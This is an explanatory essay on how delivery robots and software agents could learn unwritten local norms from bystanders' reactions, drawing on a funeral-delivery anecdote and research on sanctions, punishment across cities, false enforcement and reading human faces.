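# Learning unwritten local norms from the reactions of bystanders

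## The problem: a newcomer who has not been told the rules

Social norms are the informal rules of a group, such as how loudly to talk, how close to stand, and when to keep out of a room. People learn many of them without being told, by watching others and noticing how they react when somebody gets one wrong. Delivery robots and software agents now enter the same places as people, and the companies that build them seldom know the rules of a particular chapel or group chat. Researchers study whether a machine could learn those rules from bystanders' reactions, and how far it should trust those reactions.

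A human courier had a version of this problem on 25 November 2026, at a funeral in Alabama. The dead man's father was speaking at the lectern when a DoorDash food delivery driver came in through a side door. The driver hesitated, saw where he was, apologised and asked, "DoorDash for Sarah?", according to WSB-TV's *‘DoorDash for Sarah?’ Delivery driver accidentally crashes funeral service* (2026). The mourners laughed, and even the widow smiled. His delivery instructions had mentioned a side door, and he had picked the wrong one, according to Hits 97.3's *DoorDash Driver Goes Viral After Accidentally Delivering Food During a Funeral* (2026). Thakur recounts in *How did a DoorDash driver end up at a funeral?* (2026) that the eulogist joked that the dead man had placed the order, and mourners invited the driver to walk through the service to find his customer. On his way across, he raised the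 drink towards the casket. He later found the video online and apologised again.

The driver probably learned less from the mourners than it seems. He hesitated and apologised before anyone had reacted, so he evidently already knew the rule that one does not interrupt a eulogy. The mourners' reactions showed him only that this family, on this day, did not mind the interruption and rather enjoyed it. A delivery robot with no notion of what a funeral is would have as evidence only a burst of laughter, a joke and an invitation to come through. From these, a simple learner would conclude that people enjoy having eulogies interrupted. To reach the driver's conclusion, the robot would have to know that people can forgive a breach without giving up the rule, and that the next family may not laugh.

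A *norm* is a group's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, which its members uphold through their reactions. A *sanction* is any reaction that conveys disapproval and makes a behaviour less rewarding, from a glance to exclusion from the group; approval, such as the mourners' invitation, is a positive sanction. A *bystander* is someone who watches an agent or is affected by its actions but is not its user, owner or trainer. This includes the mourners but not Sarah. A *newcomer* is an agent that enters a group whose norms it does not know. The driver was new to the family but not to funerals, and most real newcomers are probably like him, ignorant of some rules and quite sure of others.

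### Norms, habits, tastes and laws

Suppose the robot waits in the doorway and watches. People sit in rows, wear dark clothes and keep their phones out of sight. Some of these behaviors are normative and some are not, but the robot cannot tell which by watching alone. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014) make this point about child marriage in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*. The kind of practice it is depends on why parents follow it, but it looks the same from outside whether they do so from calculation, tradition, conviction or social pressure.

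Their test rests on two kinds of belief about other people: *empirical expectations*, about what others do, and *normative expectations*, about what others think one should do and whether they might punish someone who doesn't. A social norm exists where people hold both kinds of belief and prefer to conform provided both are true. The "others" are a limited set, which Bicchieri and colleagues call the reference network. For a mourner, this might be the relatives and friends at the funeral.

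A shared habit fails the test for a social norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning. Nearly everybody does this, but not because their neighbours do. Driving on the right passes half the test. Drivers keep right because they expect other drivers to, but they would do so to avoid a crash even if no one else cared which side they used.

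One person's taste is harder for an outsider to distinguish from a norm. Bicchieri and colleagues use the term "personal normative belief" for an individual's own view of what people should do, regardless of what others think. A mourner who cannot bear the smell of fried food may glare at the courier's bag, and that glare looks the same as one that enforces a group rule. Across a whole population, people's own views can also differ from what they expect others to think. In interviews that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of their peers would be. Bystanders who misjudge each other in this way could frown at someone for breaking a rule that hardly any of them believes in.

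The line between norms and laws is blurred. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) treats laws as one sort of explicit norm, which people can state in words as a rule. Implicit norms, such as the right distance from a conversation partner, are ones people recognise case by case and cannot put into a single formula. Norms can also become laws. *Understanding Civility* mentions rules of politeness about sacred places that gradually acquired legal force. For a newcomer, the useful difference is that a law has a text, which a legislature can change on a known date. A robot can therefore load the traffic code before it leaves the depot, but there is no published code for how to behave in the chapel.

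Sanctions are valuable evidence because they help to separate what people merely do from what they demand of one another. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that some norms carry no sanctions at all, and people often follow a norm even when nobody could catch them breaking it. When everyone else obeys a rule, newcomers have no rebukes to learn from until they break it themselves.

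### Detecting, attributing, adjusting

*Normative competence* is the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust. Each step depends on the one before it, and the courier could get any of them wrong during those few minutes in the chapel.

Disapproval is hard for a robot to detect at a funeral because the usual signs of it, silence and pained faces, are there before the robot arrives. If it read silence or a distressed face as disapproval, it would find disapproval everywhere, but if it ignored both, it could miss a real rebuke from someone too upset to speak. Laughter is also hard to interpret because it can be a welcome or it can be ridicule, which is a sanction.

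Attribution means working out which feature of a behaviour a reaction was about. The press accounts don't settle what the mourners were laughing at. WSB-TV places the laughter after the driver's question, so they may have been laughing at his words. Thakur writes that they laughed as he appeared, so it may have been at the sight of a man with a takeaway bag in a sanctuary. Or they may have laughed mainly because the dead man, who his widow said liked a dry one-liner, would have laughed too. If someone had hissed instead, the hiss could equally have been about the driver opening the wrong door, walking in during a speech, speaking aloud or bringing food into a chapel, all of which he had done within a few seconds.

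An agent that has found the right cause can still draw the wrong lesson. "Never use a side door" would fail every customer whose instructions call for one. "Never enter a funeral home" would be too broad, because people who work there order lunch too, and "stay out of this chapel on Wednesdays" would be too narrow. The driver judged his adjustment well. He went on only once the mourners had invited him, made a small gesture of respect as he passed, and did not take the laughter as permission to do as he liked.

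One can measure this ability by comparing the agent with an imaginary twin that knew the group's norms from the start. The less the agent falls short of the twin, on average across the kinds of group it might enter, the more competent it is. Some shortfall is sometimes unavoidable, because an agent that can discover a rule only by breaking it has to break it to learn it, perhaps at someone's funeral. A competent agent may also still behave badly, since an agent that can predict rebukes can also predict when nobody will notice a violation.

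### Why designers cannot write the list in advance

A designer could instead program the rules in. The classic approach is to write a *reward function*, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, higher for better. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent then tries out actions and gradually learns to favour those that bring the highest total over time. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a completed order and loses 1 for every minute of delay. Going round the building takes four extra minutes and earns the robot 6 points, while going through the chapel earns it 10. The robot goes through the chapel because its reward function doesn't account for the mourners. The designer can add a penalty for interrupting funerals, but will then also need penalties for interrupting weddings, exams and prayers.

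A full list of norms would be very long. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 15 ordinary behaviours, such as talking, eating, crying and using a mobile phone, in 10 situations, including a funeral. That makes 150 combinations per society and 13,500 in all. Even this is coarse, since it does not cover carrying someone else's dinner past a casket, and a national average could not have predicted one Alabama family's sense of humour.

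The entries also go out of date. Eriksson and colleagues could compare their answers for 12 of the behaviours with a survey from 2000–2003. Averaged over the ten situations, crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, by about half a point on a six-point scale, while flirting and arguing had become less acceptable in most of them. Norms can shift faster than that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, old patterns often end abruptly, and new norms can form quickly even among strangers.

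A newcomer can't work out many norms by good sense alone, because they are arbitrary. In seventeenth-century England, the length of a man's hair showed whether he sided with king or parliament, and each side took the other's haircut as a sign of vice or stupidity. Researchers call a norm a "silly rule" if people enforce it although its content neither helps nor harms anyone directly. Other norms are hard to write down. *Etiquette in the Context of Death and Dying* describes the etiquette of grief as largely a "felt sense" that something is not okay, which is hard to turn into code.

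A serious objection to all this is that a language model trained on human writing already has the common sense required. Leibo and colleagues recall a standard example from 2016, a cleaning robot that should throw away stray sweet wrappers but not stray phones. Researchers then assumed that somebody would have to specify such common sense piece by piece, but now one can simply tell the system to behave as a human janitor would. The survey lends this some support, since Eriksson and colleagues found that societies rank the 150 combinations in much the same order and describe the variation between societies as relatively small. (More than half of their respondents were students, and the average age was 27, so the agreement may partly be among the young and educated.) A robot with a good language model would therefore know, as the driver did, that one should not interrupt a eulogy. This makes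 the problem much smaller, but the robot would still have to learn what general knowledge leaves open, such as the customs of a particular congregation, a rule the group adopted last month, or the mood of a particular family.

### Reactions compared with ratings

When designers cannot write a reward function, they commonly ask people for judgements, called explicit feedback, and build one from the answers. For example, a customer rates a delivery in stars, or a paid rater marks the better of two chatbot replies. After many such comparisons, a program fits a reward function that gives higher numbers to the kind of reply that raters prefer. A bystander's reaction also carries information about what people find acceptable, but in a much less convenient form.

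A rater answers every question on the sheet, but a mourner, whom nobody has asked, reacts only after noticing the agent, minding what it does and deciding that a response is worth the trouble. Sanctioning someone burdens the person who does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the resulting dilemma, in which everyone gains if someone rebukes the offender, but each person would rather leave it to somebody else. Reactions are therefore sparse, and the agent can infer little from their absence, since silence in the chapel might have been consent, good manners or grief.

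A rater also knows which two replies are being compared, whereas a bystander who frowns has seen only what the agent did, not the alternative it might have chosen. A company can select its raters, brief them and check whether they agree, but a robot at a funeral cannot easily tell whether the man shaking his head is the dead man's brother or a stranger who came in to escape the rain. Only the brother belongs to the reference network, the people whose expectations make up the norm. At a funeral there is usually someone to ask, such as the director or a close relative. In a crowd on a pavement there may be no such person, nor any other recognised way of settling which behaviour the group will punish (what the field calls a "classification institution").

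Despite these defects, bystanders' reactions contain information that ratings leave out. If Sarah had rated her delivery, she would have rated the food and the wait. The people whose service the driver interrupted had no way to rate the delivery, and the same is true of almost everyone a delivery robot passes. On the spot, the agent can learn their norms only from what they do in front of it, so how much it can learn depends heavily on how often people correct strangers and how they do it.

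## How people punish strangers: experiments in Athens and sixteen cities

People correct strangers much less often than they disapprove of them. The clearest evidence comes from Syntagma, the main station of the Athens metro, where a team of six spent four working days in 2011 breaking rules on purpose. In *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) tested whether passengers would rebuke a person they would probably never meet again. About 650,000 passengers a day use the two lines that cross at Syntagma, so nobody who spoke up could expect to gain from it later. The passengers did not know they were part of an experiment.

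The team broke two rules, 150 times each. The first is to stand on the right of an escalator so that others can walk up on the left. A team member stopped on the left and blocked the person behind for about eight seconds. The team member ignored any first request to get past, and only a second request counted as enforcement. The other rule is not to litter. A team member waited for a lone passenger, walked ahead, and dropped a piece of coloured paper or an empty water bottle three or four metres in front of them. A colleague pretending to read a newspaper checked that the passenger had seen the littering.

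Passengers enforced the escalator rule in 29 cases (19.3%) and the littering rule in only six (4%), for a total of 35 out of 300 (11.7%). Eight more people asked the escalator blocker to move but gave up after one attempt. Men spoke up about twice as often as women (23 of 148 men, 12 of 152 women). Neither the offender's sex nor height made a detectable difference. A man of 1.90 metres drew ten rebukes in 100 attempts, and a man of 1.70 metres drew twelve.

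Most bystanders who said nothing did mind. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis described the same scenes to 150 passengers waiting on the platforms, and 91% of those who heard about the litter said it would bother them "quite a lot" or "a lot", compared with 45% of those who heard about the blocked escalator. Among people who would mind but would not intervene, the most common reason was fear that the offender would retaliate, given by 72% for the litterer and 45% for the escalator blocker. Some thought an eight-second delay was too short to argue about, and some would leave the bottle to the cleaners.

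Oddly, people minded littering more than standing on the left of the escalator, but rebuked it less often. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis favour the explanation that nearly everyone knows the rule against littering, so a litterer probably doesn't care what others think and might turn nasty, while someone standing on the left may simply be new to the metro. In the survey, 89% of respondents thought that most or all passengers knew the littering rule, and only 33% thought so of the escalator rule. These figures fit that explanation, but they also fit another, that a request to move aside sounds less like a lecture and so provokes less anger. If the first explanation is right, an agent that is visibly new to a place should get more corrections than one that seems to be breaking the rules deliberately.

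### Silence is weak evidence of approval

Suppose a robot drops a bottle in the same corridor and one passenger walks by without a word. The robot initially put the chance that people there consider littering unacceptable at 50%, and it assumes that nobody objects to acceptable behaviour. At the Athens rate, the passenger had a 96% chance of staying silent if littering is unacceptable and a 100% chance if it is acceptable. The robot should therefore lower its estimate from 50% to 49%. It would take 73 silent passengers in a row to bring the estimate down to 5%, or 14 on the escalator, where people object more readily.

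Even this calculation overstates the evidence from silence, because it treats each passenger as an independent witness, and people take their cue from one another. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a January 2026 study that used written scenarios, reports this effect. If one person's silence makes the next person's silence more likely, 73 silent passengers provide much less evidence than 73 independent opinions would.

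People who stay silent can still show what they want by what they do. On the Athens escalators, 91% of the passengers who had not enforced the rule walked on up as soon as the offender stepped to the right, so they had wanted to get past all along. A robot that looked only for frowns and rebukes would miss this good evidence that it was in the way.

A learner also cannot tell how serious an offence is by counting rebukes. In Athens it would conclude that standing on the left is about five times as bad as littering, although passengers considered littering worse. In a follow-up in Cologne by Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach, one offender dropped a coffee cup on the platform and another dropped a cup and a bag of rubbish. People consider the bag the worse offence, but witnesses did not react to it more strongly, according to the University of Innsbruck.

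All these offenders were human. People might rebuke a delivery robot more freely than they would a litterer, because it is unlikely to hit them, or they might see no point in talking to it.

### The same offence in 57 societies

How strongly silence suggests that a behaviour is acceptable depends on how readily people object, which varies from place to place. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people how one should respond to various breaches, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Participants rated four responses: making an angry remark, talking to someone else about the offender, avoiding the offender in future, and doing nothing.

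In almost every country, the worse people thought an act was, the more appropriate they found all three sanctions (an angry remark, gossip and avoidance) and the less appropriate they found doing nothing. Sanctions are therefore evidence of how wrong people think an act is nearly everywhere. Countries differed in which sanction people preferred and whether they preferred any sanction to doing nothing. People rated doing nothing highest in 31 countries and the angry remark highest in 26. In 17 of the 31, the most acceptable sanction was gossip, and in Thailand it was avoidance.

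Countries that approved more of gossip tended to be richer and to approve less of physical confrontation (a correlation of −0.72, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation) and avoidance (−0.57). Gossip is hard for a newcomer to learn from, because people gossip with each other and not with the offender. A robot that plays music at a funeral in such a country may get a bad reputation without ever observing disapproval.

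These are opinions about how to respond, drawn from convenience samples, and people may act differently. In countries where people rated a sanction as more appropriate, they also reported using it more often. But in the Athens survey, 19% of respondents said they would confront a litterer, almost five times the share who did so in the experiment. The direction of the differences between countries is probably more reliable than people's predictions about whether they would confront someone.

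Smaller studies suggest that cultures differ both in how people show disapproval and in how observers interpret it. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) compared 398 people in Britain, Spain and China, and found that the Chinese participants exerted more social control over uncivil strangers than the British did. A bystander's silence should therefore be stronger evidence that a behavior is acceptable in China than in Britain. In *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms* (2015), participants thought it most likely that someone had broken a norm when a group looked angry, less likely when it looked sad, and least likely when it looked neutral. Greek participants, though, treated sadness as about as strong a sign as anger, so a robot that responded only to angry faces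 would miss a signal that observers in Greece use.

### Punishing the generous

People sometimes punish others for behaving well, which researchers call *antisocial punishment*. The arithmetic about silent passengers left this out by assuming that nobody objects to acceptable behaviour. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, measured antisocial punishment among 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities with a *public goods game*, a laboratory model of joint efforts in which people can benefit without doing their share.

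Four anonymous players, connected only by computer, each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group receives 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. Each player ends with 32 tokens if everyone contributes everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 44.

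In one version the round ends there, while in the other the players see what each of them gave and can then punish one another. Every penalty point costs the punisher one token and the target three, and a player can assign up to ten points to each of the others. Nobody learns who punished them. The same four people play ten rounds of each version.

Herrmann and colleagues counted punishment as antisocial when the target had given at least as much as the punisher. They found it in all 16 cities. In some, players punished these targets as harshly as they punished free riders, who had given less than the punisher. The table lists the cities from the most antisocial punishment to the least.

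| City | Share of punishments aimed at players who gave the group average or more | Average contribution without punishment (of 20) | Average contribution with punishment (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscat | 51% | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 37% | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Riyadh | 41% | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Samara | 39% | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Minsk | 41% | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Istanbul | 37% | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Seoul | 32% | 7.9 | 14.7 |
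| Dnipropetrovsk | 37% | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| Copenhagen | 36% | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Bonn | 30% | 9.2 | 14.5 |
| Zurich | 31% | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Chengdu | 27% | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| St. Gallen | 34% | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Nottingham | 24% or 38% | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 30% | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Boston | 27% | 9.3 | 18.0 |

The percentages follow from a reanalysis by Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, who used the group's average as the yardstick instead of the punisher's own contribution, so they don't fall in quite the same order as the cities. (For Nottingham, their text and their table disagree.)

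The option to punish almost doubled contributions in Boston and nearly tripled them in Melbourne, but it did not raise them in Muscat, Athens or Riyadh. Cities with more antisocial punishment tended to have lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. Free riders also responded less to punishment where antisocial punishment was common, plausibly because they could not expect better treatment if they gave more.

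A penalty in this game comes without an explanation, much as a scowl does. A player who took a penalty to mean they had given less than average would have been right nearly three times in four in Boston, but only about half the time in Muscat, which is no better than chance.

Revenge accounts for part of the punishment of good contributors. Players penalised in one round were harsher towards good contributors in the next. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, such as a taste for dominance, resentment of do-gooders, and a dislike of anyone who departs from what the rest are doing. The label "antisocial" may not fit that last motive, because a group that punishes people for giving more than the others may be enforcing its own norm, "give what everyone gives". A newcomer who dismissed the penalties as spite would fail to learn that norm.

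Antisocial punishment was harsher in places where citizens were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging and where the rule of law was weaker. But the players were all students, and their behavior in the laboratory is a poor guide to how often people sanction each other outside it. In the game, 89% of the Athens students punished somebody at least once, whereas in the Athens metro fewer than 12% of bystanders did. Punishing in the laboratory is cheap and anonymous, with no risk of being confronted in person afterwards, so the game is more like an anonymous online forum than a station platform.

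### Enforcing a rule one privately rejects

A person who rebukes someone for breaking a rule may not believe in the rule either. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, call this "false enforcement", and they produced it in an experiment with three cups of non-alcoholic wine. All three came from the same bottle, but the researchers had added vinegar to cup C. Each student graded the wines at a computer after seeing the grades of four supposed fellow tasters, whom the computer simulated. The four praised A and graded B, which was identical to A, below C. A last simulated taster, who graded after the student, gave A and B the same top grade.

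Of the 51 students whose data survived, 27 graded B below A. All the students then graded the other tasters' skill, half publicly and half anonymously. Those who had gone along with the majority gave the lone dissenter lower marks than the majority when the others could see, but higher marks when the marks were anonymous. A second experiment replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless academic text. Conformists again favoured the majority in public but rated the two sides about equally in private.

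Willer and colleagues argue that people who have given in to social pressure worry about seeming insincere, and that criticising a dissenter makes them look like true believers. A third experiment suggests that this works. Students read about a person who had publicly praised the meaningless text. They guessed that he privately liked the text more if he had also given a critic of it a low mark (7.7 against 6.3 on ten-point scales). But Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point to evidence that audiences are often alert to this ulterior motive.

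The effect has limits. The students risked nothing by marking down a dissenter, and the Athens experiment shows how much people hold back when a rebuke might have consequences. In a pilot version, the majority praised the wine with vinegar in it, but the students trusted their own taste. False enforcement therefore seems to need some real doubt about the right answer, or stronger pressure than a wine tasting creates. An opinion about wine is also only loosely a norm.

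How much this matters to a newcomer depends on what it is trying to learn. Bicchieri and colleagues define a social norm as resting partly on what people believe others expect of them. A false enforcer's rebuke is good evidence of those beliefs but poor evidence of what the group would like. A robot that learned the rule from public rebukes would stay out of trouble, but it would also help sustain a rule that most of the members might be glad to drop. It would have to ask them privately to find out whether they want to keep the rule.

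### Judging the punisher along with the act

People can punish out of revenge, conformity or insecurity, so observers have reason to wonder about a punisher's motives. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, found that people judge the punisher's motives and the punished act together, and built a mathematical model of this process. Their participants read stories about invented societies in which, for example, an authority catches someone "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of the offender's "jats". The made-up words kept participants' existing opinions from influencing their answers. Participants rated how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the authority was, both before and after learning the authority's choice.

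In the model, an observer imagines that the authority gives each possible punishment a value and tends to choose a punishment with a high one:

*value = a × (cost or benefit to the punisher) + b × (effect on the target) + c × (fit between the punishment and the wrongness of the act)*

The weights *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the punisher's motives. A selfish punisher has a large *a*, and a just one has a large *c*. A punisher with a grudge has a negative *b*, so hurting the target counts as a gain. The observer doesn't know the weights or how wrong the act was, and uses Bayes' rule to infer both from the punishment, giving more credence to combinations that would have made it likely and less to the others. A harsh penalty might come from a fair authority facing a grave offence, or from a spiteful one facing a trivial offence. The observer's conclusion depends on what they believed beforehand.

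The participants reasoned in much this way. Punishment convinced them that an unfamiliar act was wrong when the story described the authority as caring about justice, and had much less effect otherwise. When they already thought the act harmless, they hardly changed their minds about it and concluded instead that the authority was unjust and biased. They also learned more from a punishment by the target's ally than from one by a competitor. In the first experiment, the model's predictions of how much people would revise their view of the act correlated at 0.93 with their answers, even for stories the researchers had not used to fit the model. The correlation was much lower for judgments of the authority's selfishness (0.32), though in that experiment the authority neither lost nor gained anything by punishing.

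The punishers in these stories have authority that a stranger on a platform lacks, so the results apply to bystanders only by analogy. They still suggest that a robot needs to know something about the person scowling at it. If Sarah, the customer at the Alabama funeral, had winced when her food arrived, that would have been better evidence of a breach than a scowl from a rival company's courier.

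Repeated punishment does not always bring people to agree that an act is wrong. In a final experiment by Radkani and colleagues, participants saw an authority punish daxing harshly on four days running. Those who were unsure about daxing at first but trusted the authority came to agree with those who had thought it wrong from the start, but those who had believed it harmless did not. After the fourth punishment they were still two points away from the others on a seven-point scale, and the two groups now also disagreed about the authority's motives. In the model, this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. A robot that starts out convinced that its behaviour is harmless could likewise take every new rebuke as further proof that people are prejudiced against robots.

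## Inferring what people want from their faces: the EMPATHIC experiments

To learn from a scowl, a robot has to estimate from a person's face how good or bad its last action was. One way to do this builds on *inverse reinforcement learning*, a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what somebody did in various situations and a model of what each action leads to, and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would have been the best choice.

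Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. If a courier walks round a chapel instead of through it, the reason could be a penalty for disturbing mourners, a fondness for the garden or a wish to make the job last longer. A reward of zero for everything also fits, because it makes every route equally good. Ng and Russell preferred simple functions that make the observed behaviour clearly better than the alternatives, which yields a single answer but not necessarily the right one.

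A Bayesian learner keeps all the candidates and shifts its belief among them as evidence arrives. The evidence can be people's reactions instead of their actions:

*P(reward function | reactions) ∝ P(reward function) × P(reaction 1 | reward of event 1) × P(reaction 2 | reward of event 2) × …*

The left side is the learner's belief in one candidate after seeing the reactions. The first factor on the right is its belief beforehand. Each remaining factor is the probability of one observed reaction, given the reward that the candidate assigns to the event behind it. The learner computes this product for every candidate and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The formula assumes that the reactions are independent and that the learner already knows which event each reaction was about.

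### A taxi that loses its passengers' money

To use the formula, a learner needs to know how faces respond to good and bad events. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Their 17 volunteers, mostly computer science students, each sat in an isolated room and watched a simulated taxi drive around a small grid. Each volunteer started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions. They earned $6 for every passenger the taxi picked up, and lost $1 when it hit a roadblock and $5 when it hit a parked car. The taxi drove badly by design, choosing at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. The researchers told the volunteers only that they were recording reactions "for research purposes", so that nobody would pull faces to instruct the taxi.

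EMPATHIC has two stages. In the first, software measured the movements of each viewer's face and head. A neural network then learned to predict, from a short stretch of these measurements, whether the viewer had just seen a gain of 6, a loss of 1 or a loss of 5. The network received no information about the game, so that the researchers could later apply it to other tasks.

In the second stage, a program uses the trained network to infer rewards it hasn't been given. There are six ways of assigning the three rewards to the three objects, and the program starts by treating them as equally likely. Suppose that people nod after 30% of gains and 10% of losses, and frown after 10% of gains and 40% of losses, whatever the size of the loss. A viewer nods when the taxi picks up a passenger and frowns when it hits a parked car. Two of the six assignments make passengers the valuable object. Their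 combined probability starts at 33%, rises to 60% after the nod and reaches 71% after the frown. The program still can't determine whether parked cars or roadblocks are worse, because the example assumes that people frown at both equally often. The real viewers' reactions caused much the same difficulty, since single gestures looked alike after small and large losses.

(The actual network gives the probability of each reward given the face, where the formula above needs the probability of the face given the reward. Multiplying the network's outputs leads to the same ranking if the three rewards are equally common in the training data, which they should roughly have been, given how the taxi chose its targets.)

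The six researchers first tried to infer the objects' values from faces themselves. They watched an excerpt from each of the 17 viewers, with the face visible and coloured shapes hiding what the objects were, and ranked the three objects by value. On average they ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best researcher scored 78%, the only score clearly distinguishable from chance, and one scored below 50%. The faces therefore contained some information about rewards, but most of the researchers could detect little of it.

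The network also beat chance on new sessions from the same 17 people (p = 0.002). In a harder, live test, the taxi updated its estimate of the rewards during a single session and changed its driving to match. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran this test at home with ten friends, who had no money at stake and did not appear in the training data. The taxi earned more than random driving would have in nine of the ten sessions, and in seven it ended up assigning the highest probability to rewards that lead to the best driving. It assigned a high probability to passengers being the valuable object in only three sessions.

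For the transfer test, 14 of the original volunteers watched a robot arm sort objects into a recycling bin. They earned $2 for each can it put in the bin and lost $1 for anything else. The network scored each of eight arm movements by how positive the viewers' faces looked. With scores averaged over all the viewers, its ranking of the movements correlated at 0.70 with the true ranking (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance). This is impressive for a network trained on a taxi game, but it had trained on the same people's faces. It also needed many viewers at once, and a robot in a doorway may have only one.

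### Smiles, blank faces and boredom

Smiles were among the most common gestures in the taxi videos, but they were no more closely tied to gains than to losses. Several earlier systems had counted every smile as approval. Cui and colleagues found frowns and nods more useful, and these typically started about a second and a half after the event.

An earlier experiment had shown the same problem on a smaller scale. Hayes, Moosaei and Riek (2016), in *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes in a Learning from Demonstration*, asked 11 people to teach a small humanoid robot the Hokey Pokey, a children's dance, and programmed it to get one sequence wrong. Participants frowned about two and a half times as often when the robot made mistakes as when it danced correctly, but they also smiled and nodded about twice as often, and some were probably amused. These ratios are rough because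 the counts are per sequence, not per minute, and a mistake could change the length of a sequence.

The participants also varied widely in how much they showed. Three of the 11 stood almost motionless, even when they had noticed a mistake, while another produced more than twice the average number of reactions. One participant frowned, sighed, closed their eyes, looked away and frowned again, then told the robot that it had danced correctly, so a robot that gave more weight to facial expressions than to words would have unlearned a correct dance.

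A person's reactions also change over time. *REACT* (Candon, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) contains recordings of 72 people playing a space-shooting game with a robot partner and 40 people posing for a robot photographer. In the game, the robot's spaceship sometimes crossed to the player's side of the screen to help. Players' faces moved more during these visits in the third and fourth games than in the fifth and sixth. The later visits also came at a different point in the game, so habit may not be the whole explanation. But even within the third and fourth games, players reacted more to the first visit than to the last. People posing for the photographer also became slightly less expressive over the session, although they grew livelier during the short run-up to each photo.

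A learner that ignored this history could mistake boredom for forgiveness. If a robot blocks a corridor every morning and people grimace less each week, they may have stopped minding, or they may have given up on the robot. It can stay where it is if they have stopped minding, but if they have given up on it, they may soon put it in storage.

### Strangers are harder to read

Bystanders have no stake in the robot's success, so paid viewers are a poor substitute for them. In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI*, Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) came closer to studying real bystanders by recruiting people online to watch short clips, most of which showed a person or machine failing at something. Webcams recorded 2,452 reactions from 54 viewers. The researchers trained a small network to tell from a single webcam frame whether the viewer had seen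 a failure.

On other frames from the same viewers, the model's precision (the share of its alarms that were correct) was 90 to 96%. On new viewers, two of its three versions did no better than chance, and the third averaged 64%. The test on the same viewers was probably too easy, because neighbouring frames of a video are often almost identical. The test on new viewers is closer to the situation of a robot on a pavement.

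In a successor study, *Why the face?* (2025), Parreira, Bremers and colleagues fitted volunteers with a neckband whose infrared cameras filmed their chins and cheeks from below, and analysed data from 25 of them. The neckband system detected failures with 65.8% accuracy on new people, compared with 60.6% for measurements from an ordinary camera. Always answering "no failure" would have scored about 58%. Training the system on 5% of a person's own data raised its accuracy on the rest of that person's data to 84.7%. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) also reports success when models are trained and tested on the same person, but it did not test them on new people.

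These results are more promising for agents that meet the same people every day, as in an office or a care home, and can learn what each of them looks like when annoyed. A delivery robot sees each passer-by for only a few seconds, and passers-by are unlikely to wear a neckband for it.

Reactions outside the laboratory are plentiful but hard to interpret. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for three weeks. It served 49 people in 39 sessions and made 43 errors, some planned, such as forgetting the cup. Customers visibly reacted to 42 of the errors, but they also reacted a great deal when nothing had gone wrong.

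| Behaviour | Share of errors that drew it | Share of sessions in which it occurred apart from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Laughing | 35% | 33% |
| Looking away | 23% | 56% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |
| Freezing | 14% | 0% |

The first column counts errors and the second counts sessions, so small differences mean little. Smiling and laughing are useless for spotting errors here. Grimacing, freezing and helping are excellent signs of an error when they occur, but each was absent after most errors. Grimacing, for example, was absent after about four in five.

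Delayed reactions add to the difficulty. Customers took 18.8 seconds on average to react after an error first became visible, with very wide variation, and by then a robot may have done several other things. Customers in groups offered some detail about 96% of the errors, compared with 15% for people on their own, but they also produced about forty times as much irrelevant talk per minute. Some customers objected to things the robot did on purpose, such as gripping the cups tightly. Stiber and colleagues excluded passers-by from the analysis, so it doesn't show how bystanders react to the same errors.

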